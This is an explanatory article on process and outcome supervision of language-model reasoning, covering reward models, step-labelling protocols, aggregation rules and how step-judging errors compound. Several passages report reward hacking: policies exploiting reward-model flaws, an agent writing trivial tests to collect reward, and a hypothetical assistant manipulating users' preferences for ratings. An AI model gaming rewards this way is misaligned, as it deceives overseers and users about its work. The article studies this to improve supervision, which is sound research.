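# Evaluating reasoning step by step, and whether it is a form of recursive reward modelling

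## Reasoning traces and two ways of supervising them

Process supervision trains AI systems using feedback on each step of their reasoning, given by people or by models standing in for them. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers have compared the two mostly on school mathematics, where a solution takes several steps and its final number can be checked against an answer key. But much of the interest in supervising steps comes from work that has no answer key, such as a policy recommendation or a forecast for the middle of the century. An evaluator who cannot judge such work as a whole may still be able to judge its parts. Recursive reward modelling, a proposal for having models trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones, rests on a similar hope and is easily confused with process supervision.

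### Traces, policies and reward models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text x is a product, P(x) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), in the notation of the textbook chapter *Definitions & background*. Whatever the model writes before its answer therefore becomes part of the input it uses to compute that answer. These written steps and the answer together are the model's reasoning trace.

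A model's final answer depends heavily on the steps it writes first. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that take a schoolchild between two and eight steps. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the final answer directly. This dependence on earlier text also makes early mistakes harmful, since a false line affects every line after it.

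In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the model being trained is called the policy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy takes in the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step, and each step counts as one action.

Human judgement is slow and costly, so developers collect a limited number of judgements (or of checks against an answer key) and train another model, called the reward model, to predict them and supply the scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives. This matters because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is mistaken.

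The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N separate solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions per problem and, with enough training data, gained about as much as they would have from making the model thirty times larger. Performance rose up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall, which they attributed to the risk that a wider search finds wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly.

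Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. Uesato and colleagues did this in rounds. In each round, they sampled 96 full traces per problem from the policy and fine-tuned it on the trace that the reward model scored highest for each problem. In a variant that scored individual steps, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there until the policy reached a final answer or had written 15 steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other systems that use step scores directly as rewards in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A policy trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as a reason against relying on step scores as the main reward.

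### One problem, labelled both ways

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines outcome supervision as feedback based on a final result, and process supervision as feedback for each step in the chain of thought. For outcome supervision, developers train an outcome reward model (ORM) on whether the final answer was correct. For process supervision, they train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step, using labels that originally came from people who read the steps.

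A problem from Uesato and colleagues shows the difference. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? Their policy, trained only on final answers, correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and reached the correct answer, 12.

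| Line of the trace | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | correct | correct |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The process labels here follow the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each solution. A major mistake is a step that states something false, or one that the policy would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake are labelled correct, and the mistake and every step after it are labelled incorrect. The last line is therefore labelled incorrect even though its number is right, because the label records whether all the steps *so far* are correct. A lenient reader might accept the second line as badly worded but arithmetically correct. Annotators do disagree, and the researchers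 discarded about a fifth of their step data because an annotator agreed too little with the others or because the problem was ambiguous.

Now suppose the policy had written 3 × 2 = 6 and then 6 × 2 = 14. Outcome labels would mark both lines incorrect, even though the first is correct. Process labels would mark only the second, so training would correct the line that caused the failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of identifying which steps caused an outcome "credit assignment", and it gets harder as the trace gets longer.

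ORMs and PRMs can both score individual steps, but their labels come from different sources. Uesato and colleagues attached the outcome label to every step, as in the table, and the reward model of Cobbe and colleagues gave a score after every token. These ORM scores estimate the chance that the solution will end in the correct answer, whereas a PRM of the original kind estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct.

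Zheng and colleagues write the usual form of a PRM's score as rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)), where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps up to the current one, f is the output of the trained network and σ maps that output to a value between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for a step labelled incorrect, training typically minimises −y log rₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − rₜ), which is large when an incorrect step scores near 1 or a correct step scores near 0. The PRM scores each step in the context of the problem and the steps before it.

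Neither kind of supervision requires a reward model. Uesato and colleagues count training a model to imitate full human-written solutions as process supervision, and a short program can compare final answers with the key when they are whole numbers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes programs, which check, from PRMs, which predict, and notes that a learned judge of steps can be gamed in the same way as a learned judge of results. Programs can check some steps too, and Zheng and colleagues describe a system that takes its step labels from formal proof tools, but programs can't check most reasoning in ordinary language. Steps also take more work to label. Uesato and colleagues count one to four tokens of supervision per question for a final answer, and hundreds for a written-out solution.

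### When the final result is not enough

Given that cost, outcome supervision is often the sensible choice. Uesato and colleagues recommend it when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists. For example, a developer can optimise the layout of a computer chip by measuring its power consumption and area, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

Many tasks have no such measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought (2022) made this the centre of their case for supervising steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was building an AI research assistant, and they had in mind tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, for which outcome data are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. One of their examples is the age of the first stone tools. Archaeologists can't check their estimate against a known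 answer, but they trust it because they can reason about the age of the sediment around the tools, which they infer from iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field when the sediment was deposited.

In other cases the result arrives too late to train on. For example, a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades can't be fully checked until those decades have passed. Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that AI systems would become very good at predicting consequences thirty minutes ahead but stay poor at predicting them thirty years ahead, simply because feedback on short-term predictions is plentiful.

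Even a prompt and correct answer can mislead, as the example of Tyrion's masks shows. A solution contains a trace error if its final answer is right but at least one step is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues noted that their training labels counted such solutions as correct. How much this matters depends on who uses the answer. A student needs the explanation as much as the number, and a reader who asks a factual question can hardly rely on a correct reply without seeing what supports it. Trace errors are also hard to filter out, because the easy check, comparing the final answer with the answer key, misses all of them.

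Correct answers reached through flawed steps are not rare, at least in some settings. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct final answer. An unfaithful step departs from the supplied text, but it can still be true. *GRACE* illustrates two patterns. In one, the model falls back on memorised knowledge that happens to be true. In the other, it corrects an earlier error, which remains in the trace. It is far from obvious that a trainer should penalise a self-corrected trace as heavily as one that reached the answer by luck.

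Another worry is that some easily measured results only roughly track what people want. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report, which could raise its ratings by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe the general problem as a gap between what seems good and what is good, and expected more capable systems to find that gap more often. The problem is mild in school mathematics, where bad reasoning usually leads to a bad answer.

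### Long tasks made of short ones

As a remedy, Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks", an approach known as factored cognition. People can then demonstrate each short task or give feedback on it without waiting for the long one to finish. Their example was a review of the medical literature. Someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements might first define the question precisely, then search for studies, then check whether each study was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled them and how large the risk of bias was. The last task is to summarise the studies that pass. A person can check any one of these judgements in minutes. The designer may divide the task in advance, or the system may divide it as it goes, since dividing a task is itself a task that a person can inspect.

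Stuhlmüller and Byun gave most of the credit for this to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They also recognised that end-to-end training would work against it, since training a whole system on a single measure of success nearly always improves that measure but erodes the separate meaning of the parts. They hoped that process-based systems might preserve themselves by rejecting changes that blurred the role of a component. A commenter on the post was unconvinced, and asked why the people maintaining a system would keep such a rule when optimising the whole would give better results.

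In the literature review, the question of whether a study was a randomised trial makes sense without the rest of the review. In the mask problem, the line "6 × 2 = 12" is correct arithmetic, but a reader needs the problem and the earlier lines to judge whether it belongs in the solution. Process supervision of reasoning traces inherited the idea of giving feedback on small pieces, but not always the requirement that each piece be meaningful alone.

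### Two meanings of "process-based"

In the work on mathematics, supervising the process means reading what the model wrote and judging whether it is right. The trace has to be legible, and the judgement covers only the text. Uesato and colleagues caution that a trace need not reflect the network's internal computation.

Other authors use the same term for approving actions before their results are known. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, reconstructs a version he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. An AI system thinks in isolation, without internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step. Auditors assess a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Their verdicts are the only training signal, and that signal applies only to the thinking done since the previous step. The system might spend five hours on a brainstorm that no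 human can follow and then propose sending an email. This still counts as process-based supervision, because the auditors judge the proposal and don't need to read the thinking.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all expected future reward. A MONA agent maximises rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will prove. The overseer may take as long as necessary and use a reward model or even a whole research project to make that estimate, but must not base it on what happened after the agent acted.

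Scoring every step does not by itself satisfy that condition. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, with a separate reward for each stage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, because the later reward for passing them also counted towards the stage at which it wrote them. When Farquhar and colleagues stopped counting the later reward towards the earlier stage but kept the rewards themselves the same, the agent wrote programs that did better on tests it had never seen. A PRM could therefore score every line of a trace while training still rewarded early steps for their later consequences.

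Reading a trace and approving an action both depend on an evaluator who can tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that for process-based methods to compete in general, people will have to understand more than they do now, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Recursive reward modelling starts from that need for help. Experiments can test whether splitting reasoning into steps makes a hard evaluation easier or merely longer. If splitting does help, whether it counts as recursive reward modelling depends on what that method requires of the helpers.

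## How judging a solution becomes judging its steps

Judging a solution by its steps takes three operations. Someone cuts the trace into steps, a step judge (a person, a PRM or another model) evaluates each step given the problem and the steps before it, and a rule combines these verdicts into one verdict on the whole solution. The choices made in these operations affect what the final verdict means.

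### Cutting, judging and combining

Researchers usually split a solution into steps at its line breaks. Uesato and colleagues treat each line as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, went further and fine-tuned their policy to write one step per line. They prompted it to solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, then trained it once on the solutions with the right final answer, only to teach the format. Line breaks are convenient boundaries, but they don't always separate units of reasoning. One annotator for Uesato and colleagues marked a solution as wrong because it had a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

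A problem from Lightman and colleagues' labelling interface illustrates what judging a step involves. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The policy calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands this to 5x = 6x − 14. To judge the expansion, a reader only has to check that 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 14. The reader doesn't need to know that the answer is 14, or whether the equation was set up correctly. If the policy had written the denominator as 3x + 7 by mistake, the equation would be wrong, but expanding it to 5x = 6x + 14 would still be a correct step.

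Step validity is therefore relative to what came before. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a step sᵢ deductively valid, written V(sᵢ) = 1, if and only if it follows logically from its premises. They take the premises to be the question, its context and all the previous steps. A solution S with m steps is then valid when every step is:

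V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so this is a conjunction. One invalid step makes the whole solution invalid, however many good steps surround it.

Researchers disagree about how to label the steps that follow a mistake. Uesato and colleagues label all of them incorrect. *BioPRM* (2026), a system for checking laboratory protocols, labels the places where a violation occurs and doesn't mark unchanged later steps as incorrect unless they have faults of their own. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, if an early step falsely reports a dog's bark, a later step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as incorrect, but one that only restates the situation can still count as correct. These conventions produce different training data for a PRM, but the conjunction is false under all of them because of the original mistake.

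A PRM returns probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so the rule that every step must be correct needs a numerical form. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as the product of the step probabilities, r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula. Multiplying doesn't have to assume that errors in different steps are independent, because each factor can be read as the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these is the probability that all the steps are correct. Lightman and colleagues' labels suit this reading because they stop at the first error, so every labelled step follows only steps that the annotator had accepted.

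For a PRM trained on the labels of Uesato and colleagues, the score of the last line would be enough to judge the whole solution, because each label already records whether all the steps *so far* are correct. If a possible error in line 2 lowers that line's score, it also lowers the scores for lines 3, 4 and 5, so multiplying the scores would count the same possible error four times.

The main alternative to the product is the minimum, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The two can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.97, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.80 and 0.99. The long solution scores higher under the minimum, 0.97 to 0.80. The short one scores higher under the product, 0.78 to 0.74, because multiplying ten scores of 0.97 lowers the total more than a single 0.80 does. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that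 the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. The choice made little difference in their best-of-N selection, where selecting by the product solved 78.2% of the test problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%.

The choice of rule can matter much more when the score serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy using the average, product, maximum or minimum of a PRM's step scores as the reward. On school arithmetic, the product and the maximum improved the accuracy of final answers, while the average and the minimum reduced it. On the harder MATH problems, all four reduced it. The maximum gave the best result on arithmetic, even though it rewards a solution for its single best step and so does not measure whether all the steps are valid. Both the policy and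 the PRM were small even for 2023, so this is weak evidence about which rule is best, but it does show that a rule can improve a policy's answers without measuring whether its reasoning is valid.

### What the annotators saw

Two protocols for collecting human judgements of steps have shaped most later work. Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. To qualify, candidates had to mark at least three of four solutions correctly, where three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake in each. Of 91 candidates, 21 entered the pool. Some of the others may have been careless, but the figure is a reason not to assume that anyone can do this work, even on arithmetic for schoolchildren.

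Lightman and colleagues collected far more data, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions after filtering. Their annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct and reasonable in context, and contains only computations that a reader can verify easily. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. In the main phase, annotators stopped at the first negative step. The researchers gave two reasons for this. It kept the labelling work close to that of judging a whole solution without an answer key, since checking whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

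They also chose to label mostly "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly, so a label on that step was especially informative. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer.

These annotators did not see a reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. They did see the correct final answer, which could help them notice when they had misunderstood a problem.

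This extra information complicates the claim that judging a step is easy. An annotator with a reference solution can compare the policy's work with it and look for where they diverge. An annotator with only the correct final answer knows that if the policy's answer is wrong, the solution contains a mistake, and that they should keep looking until they find it. A reader assessing a policy recommendation has neither a reference solution nor a known answer. If they find no mistake, there may be none, or they may have missed it.

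Uesato and colleagues' figures suggest that annotators agree less reliably about a solution's steps when its final answer gives no hint that anything is wrong. When annotators looked for the first incorrect step in the training solutions, pairs of them agreed 92% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.915. (Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.) On test solutions that had all reached the right answer, annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether the full trace was correct, but κ was only 0.34. Most of these traces were correct, and two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree. The reported figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The researchers' explanation for the difference is that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a clear-cut mistake, whereas mistakes in a solution with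 a right answer can be subtle. The two tasks were not identical, so the κ values aren't strictly comparable.

The labelling rules also make some steps easy to check by definition. Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, a correct step that packs a long calculation into one line is labelled negative, because a reader can't verify it easily. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subject areas, similarly counts a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify. Training for this may be sensible, since it pushes the policy towards reasoning that people can follow. But the labels then mix correctness with legibility, so a high score isn't evidence that a difficult argument would have been easy to check in its natural form.

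A trained PRM is given only the problem and the steps, as in the formula of Zheng and colleagues, and has to predict how an annotator who had the answer would have judged them. It can help with unsolved problems only if what it learned from solved ones generalises. Whether it does is an empirical question, as is whether people judge steps more accurately than whole solutions.

### A right answer from wrong steps

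The face-mask trace is invalid under the conjunction, although its answer, 12, matches the answer key. Its first line is valid, so V(s₁) = 1, but its second assumes there are two days in a day, so V(s₂) = 0.

The second line contains a false statement about days and a correct multiplication. The multiplication follows from the first line and the question, which asks about two days. A judge would pass the line if asked whether 12 follows from the available premises, but fail it if asked whether everything in it is true. If the line were split in two, only the false statement would fail, but the solution would still fail under the conjunction. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the policy used a false rule or used the right rule and described it badly.

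In other cases two real errors cancel. A question in Ling and colleagues asks by how much the chance of rolling more than 3 on a six-sided die exceeds the chance of rolling two even numbers in a row. The correct probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, which differ by 1/4, or 25 percentage points. The model wrote 1/3 and 1/12, which are both wrong but also differ by 1/4. The final answer can also contradict the trace. In a solution from Uesato and colleagues about a leaking boat, the trace ends with the boat having taken in 1.6 litres of water, but the final answer given below it is 16, which is correct.

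Cases like these make it hard to define a valid step by the final answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had used the idea of a correct step informally, and proposes two axioms to define it. The first is that if every step is correct, the final answer is correct. The second is that if any step is incorrect, the final answer is incorrect, and the face-mask trace violates it. The paper's proof then treats a step as correct whenever at least one solution with the right answer contains it. By that test "there are 2 days in a day" is a correct step, since it appears in a solution that reaches the right answer, 12. This test differs from what the annotators were judging, but it may be a workable approximation for problems where bad reasoning seldom succeeds, and it is close to the idea behind labels that researchers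 compute from a policy's completions.

### Conditions for a sound split

A good verdict on every step guarantees a good solution only if the steps cover everything that matters to the result, a judge can check each step from stated premises, and correct steps together imply a correct solution.

Coverage fails when something important happens outside the steps. In the boat problem, a judge who read only the lines of working would not see the jump from 1.6 to 16. Uesato and colleagues count the line with the final answer as a step, so their definition of a trace covers the jump. How the policy interprets the question is harder to cover. Ling and colleagues describe a problem in which Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 pennies from her father and 19 from her mother. The problem asks how many pennies she has now, and the answer is 63. ChatGPT treated "pennies" as a unit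 of currency, converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. The later steps followed from the earlier ones, and the step-by-step check did not detect the misreading.

A judge can check a step only if it has the premises the step relies on, and ordinary reasoning leaves many of them unstated. *VeriCoT* (2025), which translates steps into logical formulas, gives as examples a fact from the problem ("Charlie is Bob's son") and a piece of common sense ("a father is a parent"). When a step neither follows from the earlier statements nor contradicts them, the system prompts a language model to propose the missing premises, discards any that conflict with what the trace has already established, and adds the rest. A logic program can then check whether the step follows, but it can't check whether the added premises are true.

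In deductive reasoning, if every step is correct, the whole solution is correct. This follows by induction. Suppose the facts given in the problem are true. If the first step follows from them, it is also true. If the second follows from those facts and the first step, it is true too, and so on up to the final answer. The argument only works if true premises guarantee that each step is true. If each step of a forecast is merely likely given the ones before, twenty steps can lead to a conclusion that is probably false, even if each step is reasonable to believe given its premises.

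The induction also shows only that the conclusion is true, and a true conclusion may not answer the question. In an early phase of their data collection, Lightman and colleagues had annotators label several candidates for each next step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. The steps in such a solution are all valid, individually and taken together, but they leave the problem unsolved.

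Outside mathematics, researchers may stipulate how the correctness of the steps relates to the correctness of the whole. In the records that *BioPRM* uses for its main experiments, a protocol counts as correct exactly when all its steps do. This rule holds for the labels by definition, but a protocol whose written steps all pass might still fail in a laboratory, because the steps are textual descriptions and not complete executable specifications. The system also has a separate output that judges the protocol as a whole, which need not agree with the combined step scores.

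### Steps that name their premises

Judging a step "given the problem and the earlier steps" can still require reading a lot of irrelevant material. The fortieth step of a trace has thirty-nine before it, but may depend on only two of them. When Ling and colleagues showed ChatGPT entire solutions, it approved nearly all of them, whether or not they were valid. They suspected that the irrelevant material was the reason.

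Their remedy was a format called Natural Program. The policy first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then numbers its own steps and, after each number, cites the facts and steps it used, for example "(by #1, #4)". To check a step, the system gives the judge only that step and the statements it cites. This is legitimate in deductive logic because a conclusion that follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them. But when a conclusion rests on evidence, further information can undermine it. For example, a step might reasonably conclude from one trial that a supplement is effective, even though an earlier step that it doesn't cite recorded a serious flaw in the trial. A judge shown only the cited statements wouldn't see that flaw and might accept the conclusion.

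Ling and colleagues compared presenting a step with all the premises and with only the cited ones, using six sets of problems, each with 50 valid and 50 flawed examples. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly classified 66% of the valid examples and 48% of the flawed ones when given all the premises, and 85% and 54% when given only the cited ones. The gain depended on including a worked example of checking in the prompt. Without the worked example, giving only the cited premises produced worse overall results than giving all the premises with the worked example.

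One set of problems, which asked for the last letters of several words joined together, showed no gain. Each step in such a solution depends on all the steps before it, so there was nothing to leave out, and the model detected only 6% of the flawed solutions. The citations also introduced a new kind of error. The checker rejected a step that correctly calculated April's rainfall from March's figure and the difference between the two months, because the step cited only the difference. Ling and colleagues count this as a success for rigour, which it is, but the arithmetic and the answer were both right.

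Natural Program works only if the policy writes in that format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* by having a language model identify the premises after the policy has written an ordinary solution. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify the step and that would no longer be sufficient if any member were removed. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a good step look unsupported, so they prioritized finding all the true premises. The larger models they tested found about 90% or more of them on most datasets.

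The links between steps and premises form a directed graph without loops, because no statement should depend, even indirectly, on itself (*Graph of Verification*, 2025). Mukherjee and colleagues use the graph to separate two kinds of error. A native error is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An accumulation error is a step that is valid on its own but rests on an incorrect premise, like the expansion of the wrong equation in the fraction problem. Their system uses a model only to check for native errors. It then finds accumulation errors mechanically, by following the links from steps that failed.

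The test used solutions to school arithmetic problems that had ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the share of steps each model classified correctly when it saw the full text so far, and when it saw only the premises it had itself identified.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, full text | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
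| Native error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

Checking each step against only its premises caught more errors of both kinds, but it also rejected more correct steps. The largest improvement was in accumulation errors, partly because a model given the full text had to notice when a sound step depended on a bad one, whereas the graph records those dependencies. Another model, o1-preview, produced the error labels, and when two of the researchers inspected 71 samples, they found problems with the labels in 5.

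Later systems have extended this idea. The method in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) checks each claim using only the earlier claims it has found sound and discards the rest, so a step that relied on an unsound claim loses its support. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for human readers that retrieves the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify the one they are looking at. In *VeryTrace* (2026), each step has a type that determines how it is checked. A computation must supply an expression that a program can run, and an assumption must come from the context. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires each step to state its context, explanation and conclusion, and uses a logic solver to test whether the conclusion follows. It checks steps while the policy is still writing, so each new step builds only on verified ones.

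A model writes the list of premises, just as it writes the kind of reasoning graph that *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examines for errors. The list can be wrong, and a judge who sees only the listed premises would have trouble noticing.

### How small errors combine

No step judge is perfect. A judge can reject a valid step (a false alarm) or accept an invalid one (a miss). A solution passes only if the judge accepts every step, so errors on single steps can make the verdict on the whole solution wrong. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1%, the miss rate is 10%, and errors on different steps are independent. For 20-step solutions, the chances are as follows:

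| Invalid steps in the solution | Calculation | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99²⁰ | 82% |
| One | 0.10 × 0.99¹⁹ | 8% |
| Two | 0.10² × 0.99¹⁸ | 0.8% |

A judge that is right about 99% of valid steps therefore rejects almost one in five valid 20-step solutions. At 40 steps, only 67% of valid solutions would pass. Splitting the same reasoning into more steps also lowers the pass rate, unless the smaller steps are easier to judge. If a judge who reads whole solutions wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones, a step judge can wrongly reject only about 0.5% of valid steps to do as well on 20-step solutions.

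A solution with a single invalid step has an 8% chance of passing. That might be tolerable when judging one solution, but best-of-N selection judges many. If a policy writes 50 solutions that each contain one invalid step, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.083)⁵⁰, or about 99%, and about four pass on average. If the policy also wrote one valid solution, that solution would pass 82% of the time, and would then be one of about five that passed. A system that picks the highest score instead of applying a pass mark has the same problem, because the search favours the flawed solution with the most convincing flaw.

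Actual error rates are often higher than the ones in this example. Mukherjee and colleagues report that, on arithmetic solutions that reached the right answer, Llama 3.1 70B classified 98.6% of steps correctly when given the full text and 94.7% when given only the premises. If all those steps were valid and the errors independent, a valid solution of 20 steps would have every step accepted 76% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people corrected 46 of 450 step labels, or about 10%, that had been computed from completions in software testing. That figure includes both false alarms and misses, but either would be a serious problem at that rate.

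A developer can make the threshold for failing a step stricter, which lets fewer flawed solutions through but rejects more correct ones. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They set the threshold that low because the PRM was slightly biased towards approving steps. A strict threshold makes sense when accepting a flawed solution would have serious consequences and the policy can easily write another. It makes less sense for long solutions, which have so many steps that could fail that every solution may be rejected.

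These calculations depend heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the 50 flawed solutions all contain the same invalid step and the judge gives it the same verdict every time. Nine times out of ten, the judge rejects the step and none of the solutions passes. One time in ten, it accepts the step and about 41 pass. The average is still about four, but the chance that at least one passes falls from 99% to 10%. This is better if a developer wants most problems to be free of accepted errors. But on the problems where the judge fails, it accepts most of the flawed solutions, and their agreement looks like evidence that they are correct.

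How often a solution passes also depends on whether the judge's errors on its steps are correlated. A solution with two invalid steps passes about 8% of the time, instead of 0.8%, if a judge that misses one always misses the other. False alarms that occur together reject fewer valid solutions than independent ones. If a judge objects either to every step in a valid solution or to none, 99% of valid solutions pass.

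Asking the judge again helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three would reduce a 10% miss rate to 2.8%. Ling and colleagues tried voting with GPT-3.5-turbo on simple addition and subtraction problems. Going from one vote per step to ten raised the share of correct solutions it recognised from 86% to 92%, but raised the share of wrong ones it caught only from 38% to 40%. This is what one would expect if the model overlooks the same mistakes each time.

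The policy and the judge in that experiment were the same model, and *SymStep* (2026) criticises the method for this, since a model checking its own claims may miss its own errors. A logic solver doesn't draw inferences the way the model does, which is a strong reason to use one where the reasoning allows it. But in systems such as *VeriCoT*, a language model still translates the steps into formulas and supplies the missing premises. If that model also reads "pennies" as a unit of currency, the misreading becomes a premise, and the solver will correctly confirm everything that follows from it.

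## Whether a step is easier to judge than a solution

The calculations above assume the judge's error rates, but the case for process supervision depends on what those rates are. That case usually combines three claims: that step labels train better reward models, that they reduce wrong reasoning, and that a single step is easier to judge than a whole solution. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a PRM could select better answers than an ORM because its labels carry more information, even if an expert took as long to label each step as to judge the whole solution.

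### Similar answers, different reasoning

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Another started from a prompt with five worked examples, wrote its own solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times, and its most common final answer counted. The two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for final-answer training, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right final answer, 11.4% from the imitation version contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% from the version trained on final answers.

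Two annotators checked each of these solutions, and they often disagreed. In the table, the low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both annotators found an error, and the high end counts it if either did.

| Training | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
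| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The ranges are so wide that the exact rates mean little. But final-answer training did worse than imitation on both the strict count (7.9% versus 4.8%) and the lenient one (31.7% versus 18.0%), so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

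That difference doesn't show that step labels reduce wrong reasoning, because the imitation model learned from complete human solutions and never used step labels. The rows comparing a PRM with an ORM isolate the effect of step labels, and trace error is nearly the same in both. Choosing solutions with the PRM instead of the ORM lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in the 200 that annotators checked for each model. In reinforcement learning, the ORM did slightly better.

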